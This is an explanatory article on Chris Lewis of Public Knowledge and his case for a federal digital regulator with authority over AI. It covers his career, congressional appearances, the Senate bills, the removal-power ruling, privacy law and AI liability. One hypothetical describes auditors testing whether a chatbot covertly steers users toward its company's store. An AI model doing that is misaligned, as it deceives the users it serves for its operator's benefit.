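# Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge on a Digital Regulator for AI

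## Who is Chris Lewis, and what does Public Knowledge do?

Chris Lewis is an American advocate on communications and technology policy. Since July 2019 he has been president and chief executive of Public Knowledge, a Washington nonprofit that argues for consumers and internet users before Congress, federal agencies and the courts. He wants Congress to create a digital regulator, a new federal agency with expertise in digital platforms and the power to make and enforce rules for them. Its authority would also cover AI. Digital platforms are online services that connect users with each other, with sellers or with content, such as search engines, app stores and social networks. Lewis also wants a federal privacy law, stronger competition rules, and research on whether a publicly provided AI resource could compete with the largest companies.

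Lewis has a background in politics and telecommunications, and his standing in Washington comes largely from the organization he runs. When he took over, Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* described the group as a long-time "key player" and a leading progressive voice on media and technology policy. It highlighted the group's work on broadband, antitrust and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. House and Senate committees have since called Lewis as a witness.

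### Career

Before Lewis proposed a new expert agency, he worked in politics and then at an existing one, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Chris Lewis*, a biography from a technology-policy center at the University of Colorado, he worked on the Senate staff of Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat, and was North Carolina field director for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. He then spent more than three years at the FCC, where he rose to deputy director of the Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the commission's dealings with Congress. He also advised the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, on legislative and political strategy. The Hill's *Public Knowledge hires FCC's Christopher Lewis* lists net neutrality, privacy, the airwaves and the National Broadband Plan among his subjects there.

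Lewis joined Public Knowledge as vice president in 2012, the date given in *Chris Lewis*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. For seven years he ran the group's daily advocacy on Capitol Hill and at government agencies. In those years he also served two terms on the school board of Alexandria, Virginia.

Lewis became president and CEO in July 2019, succeeding Gene Kimmelman, who had earlier been chief counsel in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. According to Public Knowledge's announcement at the time, Lewis was the third person to lead the group, after its founder, Gigi Sohn, and Kimmelman, who stayed on as a senior adviser on competition policy. Public Knowledge's 2026 staff list, *Our Team*, still gives Lewis's title as president and CEO.

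### What the group does and who pays for it

Public Knowledge dates from 2001. Its *Mission Statement* commits it to defending free speech, keeping the internet open, and making creative works and the means of communication affordable to everyone. The statement places the group's work where copyright, telecommunications and internet law overlap. Its staff write white papers and legal analysis, file comments with agencies, testify, and hold events for officials and industry. The group took up AI fairly recently. It now has an issue area called "Trustworthy AI", and it uses its home page to ask visitors to petition Congress for a digital regulator.

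The five values in the mission statement, which include expertise and "pragmatic idealism", are mostly about how the staff should work. Lewis gave Macpherson a more political list in *Artificial Intelligence and the Path Forward for Technology Policy*, a late 2023 interview: free expression, safety (including privacy), equity, competition and support for democratic institutions. He said that all of them lead up to the idea of dignity. He also said that the group had once been "techno-optimists" but had become "cautiously optimistic" as online harms developed, and that its role is "to counter the voice of industry in policy circles".

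Public Knowledge gets some of its funding from that industry. Charitable foundations supply most of the group's revenue, and companies and individuals supply the rest. For 2024, it lists the Ford Foundation and the Democracy Fund in its top tier of donors, at $300,000 or more. The next tier, at $100,000 or more, includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Netflix. AT&T and TikTok gave at least $50,000 each, and Amazon gave at least $25,000.

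Based on the published tiers, the four large AI developers together gave between $400,000 and $1.2 million, since the next tier up starts at $300,000. Public Knowledge reported gross receipts of about $4.2 million in a tax return that appears to cover 2023. If 2024 was similar, those four companies supplied roughly 10 to 29 percent of its income. Public Knowledge caps any one corporation's contribution at 10 percent of its annual budget so that no funder can exert undue influence, but the cap does not limit the technology industry's combined contributions.

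It is hard to tell from outside whether the money shapes the group's positions. There is good reason to doubt that it does on competition. Lewis has publicly applauded the government's antitrust suits against Google and Facebook and supported bills that both companies had good reason to dislike, and some of the group's smaller donors, such as DuckDuckGo and Yelp, compete with Google. The concern is harder to dismiss on copyright, where the group and its AI donors want much the same thing. Public Knowledge defends fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, and AI developers rely on the same doctrine to justify training models on other people's work. But the group's position is much older than the AI boom. When Public Knowledge hired Lewis, The Hill noted the group's criticism of new online copyright legislation.

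### Antitrust, regulation and the two commissions

Most of what Lewis proposes depends on a distinction between antitrust enforcement and sector regulation.

Antitrust enforcement works case by case. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates a company, sues it, and has to prove that specific conduct broke a general law, such as the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization. If the court agrees, it orders a remedy for that company, such as dropping a practice or selling a division. This usually happens after the conduct, often years later. Merger review is the main exception, because the agencies can challenge a merger before it closes.

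Under sector regulation, Congress gives an agency authority over an industry, and the agency writes general rules in advance. Every company the rules cover must obey them, whether or not anyone has shown that it harmed competition, and the agency can revise the rules as the industry changes.

Self-preferencing is when a platform favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, as when a search engine places its own shopping service above rival services. In an antitrust case, the government must prove that the search engine holds monopoly power and that the practice damaged competition. If a rule already bans self-preferencing by large platforms, the only dispute is whether the company broke it. An antitrust case is slow, but it fits the remedy to the facts. A rule is quicker to apply and easier to plan around, but a bad rule harms the whole industry at once.

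The FCC regulates the communications sector by licensing use of the airwaves and writing rules for broadcasters, telephone companies and other networks. The FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law across most of the economy, largely by bringing cases against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices or for harming competition. Both are independent commissions whose members the president has traditionally been unable to dismiss at will. Neither has general authority to write rules for digital platforms as a sector, and Lewis wants the new agency to fill that gap.

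In *Testimony of Chris Lewis*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Lewis (2023) said that a digital regulator would work with antitrust enforcers, "not in lieu of antitrust enforcement". His example was the Bell System, AT&T's national telephone monopoly, which the government broke up in 1984 after a long antitrust suit. He said the FCC's involvement gave the judge a wider range of remedies. He argued that an expert regulator can check a defendant's factual claims, supply the rules on which a remedy rests, and repair the remedy later if it falls short. A court on its own is poorly placed to make such repairs, because it has to keep supervising an industry long after the trial.

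### Appearances before Congress

Lewis's main appearances as head of Public Knowledge cover more ground than AI, or even platforms.

| Date | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2021 | House Energy and Commerce Committee, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology | Unequal access to broadband, and its cost |
| March 7, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, Subcommittee on Competition Policy, Antitrust, and Consumer Rights | Competition and dominant digital platforms |
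| November 8, 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum (closed session, not a hearing) | AI, privacy and liability |
| January 23, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Committee, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology | Wireless technology and use of the airwaves |

The two House hearings dealt with the group's traditional business. At the first, Lewis addressed disparities in broadband access and affordability (*Testimony of Chris Lewis*, 2021). The second was the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Strengthening American Leadership in Wireless Technology"* (2025), where the other witnesses included executives from the wireless and cable trade associations. Lewis asked Congress to make the FCC's power to auction the airwaves permanent and to spend the proceeds on wider access. In an excerpt Public Knowledge released, he credited the country's lead in wireless technology to private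 management "carefully overseen by an independent FCC". He hopes a digital regulator could oversee platforms in much the same way.

The formal hearing most directly relevant to the proposal took place in March 2023, and its official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reining in Dominant Digital Platforms* (2023). Lewis barely mentioned AI in his prepared text. The closest he came was saying that the regulator could help shape "the future of algorithmic oversight and accountability".

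He made his case on AI eight months later, at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine of these forums in 2023 with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, because he had decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Congressional hearings are normally public, with members questioning witnesses on the record and the committee publishing a transcript. The forums were private, so outsiders know them through participants' written statements and what people said afterwards. Miller (2023) collected much of this material in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press.

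Lewis attended the sixth as one of sixteen invited participants, who also included the heads of the dating company Match Group, the Mozilla Foundation, a retail workers' union and the trade association for consumer electronics. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, allotted an hour each to privacy and liability. Lewis pressed for a national privacy law in the first hour and, by Miller's account, talked mostly about the need for a digital regulator in the second. In his written statement, he went further on AI than he had in his March testimony, writing that the agency "can and should" have expertise and authority over AI systems and the platforms that incorporate them.

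Public Knowledge loosely calls this statement "testimony". No committee was holding a hearing, and senators did not question Lewis in public, so the statement did not face the open questioning that his platform testimony did. It is still evidence of what Lewis thinks, and is among the fullest statements he has given on AI. It did not obviously influence the four senators who hosted the forums. When they published a policy roadmap based on the forums, Public Knowledge complained that it played down or passed over "key public interest values".

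### Who writes what

Lewis is the group's chief advocate, and he openly acknowledges that much of the detailed thinking behind his positions is his colleagues' work. In March 2023 he referred senators to *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, a 2019 book by Harold Feld, the group's senior vice president, as the best explanation of why the agency is needed and how it should operate. He cited the book again in his forum statement, and thanked Feld and three other colleagues for their contributions to the statement.

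Lisa Macpherson, the policy director, has also worked on the agency's design. She conducted the 2023 interview, so Lewis was answering questions from his own staff. Nicholas Garcia, senior policy counsel, writes on AI policy. He and Meredith Rose wrote the comments on AI and copyright that Lewis cited at the forum. Lewis relied on an analysis by John Bergmayer, the legal director, when he said that generative AI has no immunity under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Lewis's colleagues also appear before Congress. In October 2025, Feld (2025), in *Testimony of Harold Feld*, spoke for the group at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on government pressure on platforms.

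The division of labor matters most for the Digital Platform Commission, the specific design for a digital regulator that Public Knowledge published in April 2025. Lewis was then on a twelve-week sabbatical, which Public Knowledge had announced would run from March 10 to June 1, with Meredith Whipple, the chief of staff, as interim chief executive. The announcement gives no year, but Public Knowledge's *News & Commentary* lists his return among press releases from the spring and summer of 2025. He had prepared for the absence with senior staff and may well have seen drafts, and he had backed the general idea for years. But the paper's specific provisions are Public Knowledge's proposals, and can be attributed to Lewis personally only where he has endorsed them.

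## Why does Lewis want a new digital regulator, and what could it do about AI?

In his March 2023 Senate testimony, Lewis presented a digital regulator as a response to problems with search engines, online stores and social networks. He now wants the agency to cover AI too, mostly for the same reasons.

### The argument for an agency

Lewis told the senators that dominant digital platforms form a distinct sector of the economy. He said their power is more than economic because they control how people shop, talk to each other, find news and discuss politics. He also said people can't avoid these companies even if they want to, and cited a 2019 Gizmodo series in which the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to cut the largest technology companies out of her life. He argued that the sector needs its own laws because, at this scale, even small accidental errors can seriously harm people and businesses.

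He then argued that more competition would not be enough. Some harms would remain, since five rival social networks could all track their users. Competition is also unusually hard to achieve in these markets. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, so one company tends to end up with nearly all the users, and a platform that stands between businesses and their customers can set the terms for both. Lewis therefore wanted one expert agency to be responsible for transparency and consumer-protection rules as well as competition rules.

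Congress could write such rules itself, but Lewis doubted that it could maintain them. Its members deal with too many other subjects to master this one, and when they get a detail wrong, "it literally takes an act of Congress to fix it." An agency builds up expertise and can revise a rule when the facts change. Congress would give the agency clear instructions and then oversee it, which Lewis thought would suit legislators better than overseeing the industry directly.

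Lewis also argued that a regulator makes antitrust enforcement more effective, as the FCC did in the breakup of the Bell System. The comparison is helpful, but it favors his case because the FCC had regulated AT&T for four decades when the Justice Department sued in 1974. A new digital regulator would need years to learn as much about its companies, so it would help more with future antitrust cases than with those already before the courts.

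All this is a better argument for an expert agency than for a new one, since Congress could give the FTC the same powers and staff. Lewis did not discuss that option in his testimony, but Public Knowledge did in its *Digital Regulator Proposal*, a set of questions and answers from May 2024. The group thinks the FTC lacks experience with platforms and is not used to making rules in advance. It also thinks expanding the FCC would blur the line between regulating networks and regulating content, and might favor the networks the FCC already oversees. Public Knowledge thinks a new agency would probably cost less than retraining an old one, but gives no figures.

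### What the agency would do about AI

In his November 2023 forum statement, Lewis discussed the regulator last, after privacy and liability. Earlier in the statement, he limited its job by urging senators to avoid creating "AI policy" where existing policy is sufficient. He supported a pledge by the FTC and other agencies to keep enforcing civil rights, competition and consumer-protection law when companies use AI. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with AI would still answer to the agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

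Lewis thought the regulator's authority over AI would include algorithmic decision-making, and that it could support audits, help researchers get access to data, and keep best practices up to date. It could also help other agencies understand AI as they apply their own powers, for example by giving a bank regulator technical advice on a lending model. Finally, it could develop liability safe harbors for AI systems "when appropriate." A safe harbor protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions.

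Lewis gave each of these functions a sentence at most. He did not say whether the agency could order an audit or only encourage one, or what a company would have to do to qualify for a safe harbor.

His colleagues have been more specific. In a fact sheet released with the questions and answers under the same title, Public Knowledge calls for mandatory testing and auditing of algorithms for discrimination, general fairness and hidden self-preferencing. It also wants the agency to regulate "the safety of AI platforms." That task is broader than any Lewis named at the forum, and the fact sheet doesn't define it.

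Public Knowledge treats AI as both a tool and a digital platform. The ranking system inside a shopping site is a tool, which the agency could oversee by regulating the site, while ChatGPT itself counts as a platform. The agency would have jurisdiction over platforms of every size, since small companies can cheat their customers too, but its competition rules would be lighter for small companies. Public Knowledge also wants Congress to preserve the powers of the states and existing federal agencies.

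### The Digital Platform Commission

Feld and Macpherson's April 2025 paper, *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, proposed an independent commission similar to the FCC. Public Knowledge said the commission would conduct research, set standards, impose remedies, monitor compliance and take companies to court itself.

The paper grew out of listening sessions and a workshop with 25 experts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025), the workshop took place in July 2024, and the participants included Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, and Julie Cohen, a Georgetown law professor. They debated whether an executive agency directly controlled by the president would work better than a commission. They thought such an agency might move faster but could have trouble sharing authority with other agencies. Commissions tend to follow procedure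 more closely, especially when members of the minority party are present.

Some participants suggested a research body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would set standards and promote transparency but have no enforcement power. Most thought a regulator needed the power to make and enforce rules as well as do research. The participants did not settle whether privacy should move to the new agency or stay with the FTC.

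### Two bills in the Senate

Senators had already proposed agencies of this kind. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a bill in 2022 that Feld endorsed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*. Bennet and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced a new version the next year, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023). Ten weeks later, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). Neither of the 2023 bills became law.

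| | Bennet-Welch | Warren-Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | May 18, 2023 | July 27, 2023 |
| AI in the definitions | AI that makes decisions, generates content or ranks information | Much the same, including changes to a system after its creation |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | "Systemically important" platforms | "Dominant" platforms |
| Smaller companies | Small platforms exempt | Privacy rules and a duty of care still apply |
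| Main controls on AI | Possible rules on audits, explainability and public risk assessments | Operating licenses, yearly certification and a duty of care |
| Access for outside researchers | Yes, through a pilot program | No requirement |
| Heaviest penalty | Fines of up to 15 percent of yearly global revenue | Loss of license |

The Bennet-Welch bill is closer to what Lewis described. Its commission would have to give expert help to any federal agency that asked, and would run a research office with at least 20 staff. The licenses in the Warren-Graham bill go beyond anything Lewis requested in his two 2023 statements to the Senate. Anna Lenhart, a former congressional technology adviser, explains how they would work in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023). Once a platform passed certain thresholds for users and sales, its operator would need a license,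 and three top executives would have to certify each year that it complied with the law. The agency could revoke the license for repeated and egregious illegal conduct.

### An example: a new chatbot

Suppose a company that already runs a large online store launches a general chatbot, open to anyone.

The chatbot would probably count as a digital platform under the Bennet-Welch bill, because the definition includes online services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes." The commission could demand information about how the company manages the service and how data flows through it. Approved academics could study some of that information. If Congress also adopted Public Knowledge's audit proposal, auditors could ask the chatbot for shopping advice thousands of times and check whether it steered people toward the company's own store without disclosing that it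 was doing so.

The bill's strongest AI provisions might not cover chatbots. The commission could consider special rules on audits, explainability and risk assessments for systemically important platforms. One criterion for that label is "significant engagement among users," such as groups or shared posts. That fits social networks, but most people use a chatbot alone, so a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could argue that it did not qualify. The commission could instead use its general power to write rules that keep algorithms "fair, transparent, and safe," though the company would probably challenge them in court.

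The Warren-Graham bill has different gaps. Lenhart thinks generative AI tools would probably count as platforms because they answer queries with large amounts of information. The company behind such a tool might then have to tell users when it blocked their prompts and let them appeal, but it would not have to publish details of its training data. A startup with the same product would owe its users a duty of care but would need no license until it grew. Lenhart finds it unclear whether the bill covers nonprofit developers.

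Neither bill sets up an "FDA for AI," which usually means a general system for approving AI models before launch, as the FDA approves new drugs. Both bills would also be hard to apply to a developer that publishes its model for download but runs no service of its own. IDDP's *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2025) summarizes two workshops at George Washington University where former civil servants considered an FDA for AI along with a platform regulator.

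### Objections

Critics object first to the breadth of such an agency's powers. RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* (2022) attacked Bennet's original bill for giving the agency power over "virtually every aspect of digital platforms," backed by enormous fines, and predicted that it would severely hamper innovation. Lewis takes the opposite view of innovation, because companies that have to win customers have more reason to try something new, and dominant platforms keep such companies out. The 2023 bill lets the commission exempt classes of platforms and requires it to adapt rules to a company's size. Those provisions help small companies but do little to address the objection that the agency's remit is too wide.

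A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees. Public Knowledge uses this danger as an argument against expanding the FCC, but a new agency that dealt with the same few companies every day would face it too. The Bennet-Welch bill reserves six of the 18 seats on an advisory Code Council for platforms and their trade associations, at least three of them for the largest platforms. But the council could only recommend rules, and commissioners could not hold a financial interest in the companies they regulated. Public Knowledge relies more on having several enforcers, so that the FTC and the states could still act if the new agency did nothing.

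A new regulator could duplicate the work of existing agencies, but the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024) argued that those agencies cover the whole economy, lack expert staff and have mostly reacted to problems after they arose. Under the Bennet-Welch bill, the new commission and the FTC would have to consult each other on platform matters. The Warren-Graham commission would share enforcement of the new law with the FTC and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). Shared enforcement would let another agency act if one did not, but a company could face three federal enforcers over the same conduct.

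Speech is harder to regulate. Lewis wanted the agency to handle content moderation through transparency and due process, with rules about how platforms make decisions but little say over which posts they remove. The Public Knowledge fact sheet goes further and calls for the agency to develop content moderation guidelines "consistent with the First Amendment." Courts could strike down a guideline that violated the amendment, but a company might follow it long before anyone sued, especially if the agency was investigating that company for something else.

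The Supreme Court has also made agencies' rules easier to challenge. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Broadband Breakfast reported that Feld and Macpherson acknowledged the difficulty. Congress can reduce it by explicitly giving an agency the job of defining a term. The Bennet-Welch bill does this once, by letting the commission decide which national effects make a platform systemically important. It does not define "fair" or "safe" for algorithms, and a court would have the last word on how far those terms reach. Leaving terms open could help the agency adapt quickly, as Lewis wants, but it would also leave more to litigate.

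### Can the president fire the regulators?

Public Knowledge wanted its commission to have independence that relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent. It barred presidents from removing FTC commissioners except for causes such as neglect of duty or misconduct. In 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners despite this precedent.

In *The Supreme Court is Set to Protect the Fed but Abandon the FTC*, Lewis (2025) objected to how the justices handled the lawsuits that followed. They let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, keep working during her case, but refused the same to Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the FTC. Lewis argued that the two agencies have virtually identical structures, so the Constitution must allow protection for both or for neither. Otherwise, he wrote, the justices were making policy, and the FTC could become "a mere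 extension of the White House." Less than three weeks later, his organization backed Slaughter at the Supreme Court in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Bergmayer and Phillips, 2025).

The Court ruled against Slaughter on June 29, 2026, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* by 6 to 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

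Cook won on the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the job protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. *In Trump v. Slaughter, Supreme Court Issues Landmark Opinion Regarding Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives a narrower account, in which the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Cook stay while her case continued because she had received no proper notice or chance to respond. Either way, Lewis had correctly predicted that the Court would treat the two agencies differently. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* questioned why the Federal Reserve should be an exception.

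The ruling weakens Public Knowledge's design because the Digital Platform Commission would have the same kinds of power as the FTC. Congress could still create a commission with several members and fixed terms, but it probably could not stop a president from dismissing them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or more than a simple majority to approve it.

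The Bennet-Welch bill provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and lets three conduct business. A president could therefore dismiss both members of the other party, and the remaining three could carry on. If every decision needed four votes, the minority would have a veto, and dismissing its members would leave the agency unable to act until they were replaced. That would make the president's control less useful, but it would also slow down an agency that Lewis wants to act quickly. The research body that some workshop participants favored has a stronger case after *Slaughter*, because a body without enforcement powers might keep more of its independence, though it could not make companies do anything.

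### State law and federal oversight in 2026

The FTC soon gave supporters of a digital regulator another reason to worry. Branch (2026) reports in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC released an AI policy statement within days of the ruling. In it, the agency asserted that the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could override some state AI laws, but conceded that the Act does not expressly preempt state law. Branch sees this as an early sign of closer presidential control. The timing fits that reading, but the White House already had considerable influence over the agency because Trump had fired the two commissioners more than a year before.

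Public Knowledge wants Congress to avoid preempting state regulators, partly as a safeguard in case a federal agency fails or abuses its power. After the FTC's statement, a new law would need to rule out preemption explicitly. The Bennet-Welch bill would let state attorneys general enforce its rules, but it has no general clause protecting state AI laws. It would also stop state commissions from enforcing a federal platform rule that the new agency had decided not to apply.

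Federal oversight of the most advanced models has developed without a new agency. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In an October analysis, Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

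These measures cover models before release, which neither Senate bill would do systematically. But a company can decline a voluntary request, and it can choose its own auditor. Public Knowledge wants Congress to make audits compulsory, though its fact sheet does not specify who would choose or pay the auditors. Under the Bennet-Welch bill, the commission would have to take public comments before making a rule, and a company would have 30 days to appeal an order to a federal court.

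## Which AI harms does Lewis put first, and what rules does he propose?

Lewis puts the harms that AI already causes ahead of those it might cause later. When Macpherson asked him in 2023 about the threats from generative AI, he began with biased training data, the use of people's information without their consent, and the loss of jobs, especially creative ones. He then raised copyright and disinformation. He did not rank these harms, but at the AI Insight Forum that November he told senators the first step should be a federal privacy law.

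### Regulating uses of AI

Lewis told Macpherson that Public Knowledge does not think in terms of "AI policy" alone, because AI has many uses, each with its own benefits and risks. He wanted "highly targeted and incremental regulation" of specific applications, and opposed bans or restrictions on the technology itself. For example, a rule might require a company that screens tenants with AI to test the system for racial bias, without limiting how anyone builds the underlying model.

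Lewis thought risk mitigation was an easy place to begin. Companies would assess risks and plan how to reduce them, explain how their algorithms make decisions, and show how their systems perform on tests for bias. Academic and government researchers would get access to data. He did not think voluntary promises could replace such rules, because companies weigh their principles against growth and profit every day. He added that some firms making promises about AI had already failed to protect privacy or prevent harassment on their older services.

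This approach directs regulators to harms they can observe, and it avoids treating a spelling checker like a system that diagnoses cancer. Its weakness is that thousands of products can share one model, so a flaw in the model can appear in all of them. Lewis praised the European Union for "taking the lead" with its AI Act, which was then still under negotiation. The final version regulates many specific uses, but it also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use those models.

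### Privacy

Lewis asked senators to start from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan House bill that Congress never enacted. It was a general privacy bill, but he argued that it would also improve AI.

The ADPPA's central rule was data minimization, which lets companies collect and use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. A food-delivery company, for example, needs people's addresses to deliver meals, but training a customer-service chatbot is a different purpose, so the company would have to justify using the addresses for that too. Lewis argued that businesses would benefit from knowing in advance which data they could use to train models. Breaches would also do less damage, since thieves can't steal data that a company never collected. Consumers would no longer have to protect themselves by reading privacy policies and clicking through consent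 menus. The rule would matter less to developers who train mainly on the open web, because the ADPPA did not cover publicly available information.

The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete their data. Lewis thought deletion was especially useful for AI because it discourages companies from collecting too much, and he noted that Europeans can already ask for their data to be deleted from AI systems. Unlike a database, a trained model has no separate entry for each person, so removing one person's influence can mean retraining the model. Lewis did not say whether developers would have to do that.

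He also argued that an effective privacy law must protect civil rights. He said the ADPPA applied existing civil rights protections to new technologies, banned algorithmic bias, and required companies to assess the impact of their systems and audit them for bias. A company that screened tenants with AI would have to check whether it rejected Black applicants more often than similar white applicants. Companies need data on race to do this, but data minimization discourages them from collecting it. A privacy law therefore has to allow them to collect it for testing.

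Three years later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that experts saw almost no chance of one that year. A second bipartisan proposal had failed in 2024. The main bill in 2026 was the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April. It would give people the right to delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and some automated profiling.

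The SECURE Data Act also has a data minimization rule, but it is much weaker. It would let companies collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) quotes Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, who objected that companies could keep doing what they wanted if they disclosed it in a privacy policy. An AI developer could presumably add "training our models" to its disclosed purposes. Consumers would then have to read privacy policies again, which Lewis wanted to spare them.

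The bill would also override related state laws. According to Roll Call, 22 states have privacy laws, and Democrats argued that people in the stricter states would lose protection. Frank Pallone, who helped lead work on the ADPPA, called the preemption "sweeping." But Quinlan notes that the ADPPA would also have overridden state privacy laws, with some exceptions. Lewis's support for the ADPPA suggests that he would accept some preemption in return for strong federal rules.

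### Liability

Lewis told the forum that Public Knowledge had no comprehensive proposal on liability, but he suggested three steps.

Lewis's first rule was to check whether existing law already covers the harm. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when Lewis spoke, was still making a similar case in October 2026. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) presents an interview about her op-ed urging the government to use the laws it has. Lewis's example was copyright, where judges have spent decades balancing liability against exceptions. He warned Congress against changes that would mostly benefit a few large rights holders.

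Existing law helps victims only if AI companies have no immunity from it. Section 230 usually protects a social network when a user posts a false accusation, although the user can still be sued. Bergmayer argues in Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* that this protection does not extend to a company whose chatbot writes the accusation itself. The company has then helped create the content, and Section 230 does not cover content that a service helps develop "in whole or in part." This is true even if the chatbot's information came from other people's websites, just as someone who repeats false claims from conspiracy videos in a new video is responsible for the new video.

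Without Section 230, an AI company can still win in court, because the other side has to prove its case, but the objection is that winning would cost more. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* describes a hypothetical weak defamation suit against Google, which Section 230 would let Google end quickly. Without it, Google would have to argue that an algorithm could not have known the statement was false, which might take months of evidence-gathering or even a trial. Google can afford that more easily than a startup can.

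Matt Perault, a professor whom Bergmayer answers in the article, agreed that Section 230 does not cover language models but wanted Congress to extend it to them, at least in part. He feared that companies would otherwise offer AI only where they could afford the legal costs. Bergmayer replied that national restaurant chains can also afford food-poisoning suits better than small ones can, and that this is no reason to make it easier for small businesses to poison people. He was willing to reconsider if AI's benefits became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT was mostly "a fun toy." AI's benefits are far clearer now, so his position depends more on whether such lawsuits are holding them back.

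AI companies may also have a constitutional defense. An analysis in Lawfare compares a developer's choices about training data and human feedback to a publisher's choices about a newspaper, and argues that the First Amendment could protect both. The comparison is weaker for output that nobody at the company intended or foresaw.

Lewis's second step was to place responsibility for structural harms on developers and deployers, the companies that build AI models and those that use them in products or services. He thought they were in the best position to find and fix problems, and that users usually were not.

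Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a language model to answer customers' questions. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and the customer falls ill. Lewis would not hold the customer responsible, because the customer asked an ordinary question and could not inspect the model. The pharmacy, as the deployer, should pay if it gave the chatbot an outdated list of drug interactions or launched it without testing. But the developer should bear much of the cost if its own tests had shown that the model often invented medical facts and it sold the model to pharmacies without telling them.

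Lewis would also hold users responsible for negligently publishing what a chatbot writes. An example would be another customer who got the chatbot to write that a named pharmacist stole drugs, then posted this online without checking it.

Liability is hard to divide when both the developer and the deployer made mistakes. Lewis said the division would depend on the facts and that Congress should give judges guidelines, but he did not suggest any. He pointed out that developers and deployers are sometimes the only ones with access to the model, its training data and its test results. That is a good reason to make them liable, but it also makes it hard for a victim to prove which of them was at fault. Congress could let victims sue both companies and leave the companies to divide the liability between themselves.

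His third step was to give whoever oversees AI enough staff, money and expertise. He proposed the digital regulator for this. In the pharmacy case, the regulator could help by publishing testing standards, which a judge could use to compare what the pharmacy and the developer did with what a careful company would have done.

### The Senate's 2024 roadmap

The four senators who ran the forums published their AI roadmap in May 2024. In a Public Knowledge statement, Lewis welcomed its support for a privacy law and its attention to discrimination, workers, and deepfakes of ordinary people. He said existing harms, along with disinformation, could "unravel our society." He evidently thinks present harms can be very serious, even if they could not wipe out humanity.

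Lewis complained that the roadmap did too little to stop early leaders in AI from becoming lasting monopolies, did not mention fair use, and had no plan for long-term oversight. To provide that oversight, he again proposed a digital regulator, this time with authority to "regulate the development of artificial intelligence." That is broader than the rules on specific applications he had described six months earlier, though he did not explain what regulating development would involve.

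### Disinformation

Lewis told Macpherson a year before the 2024 election that he was worried about disinformation. Social media had made false stories cheaper to spread, and generative AI would make them cheaper to produce, so more groups could create believable ones. The stories would also be harder to spot, because investigators had often identified foreign operations by their bad grammar or cultural mistakes. Lewis doubted that technical tools would solve this, because they were not very accurate, they worked poorly in languages other than English, and people could defeat them by cropping or resaving an image.

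He was also worried because nearly all the major platforms had weakened their disinformation policies, and layoffs had left fewer people to enforce what remained. Even so, he cited experts who expected the AI threats of 2024 to be roughly like those already on social media, with the same themes and motives but more volume and perhaps more credibility.

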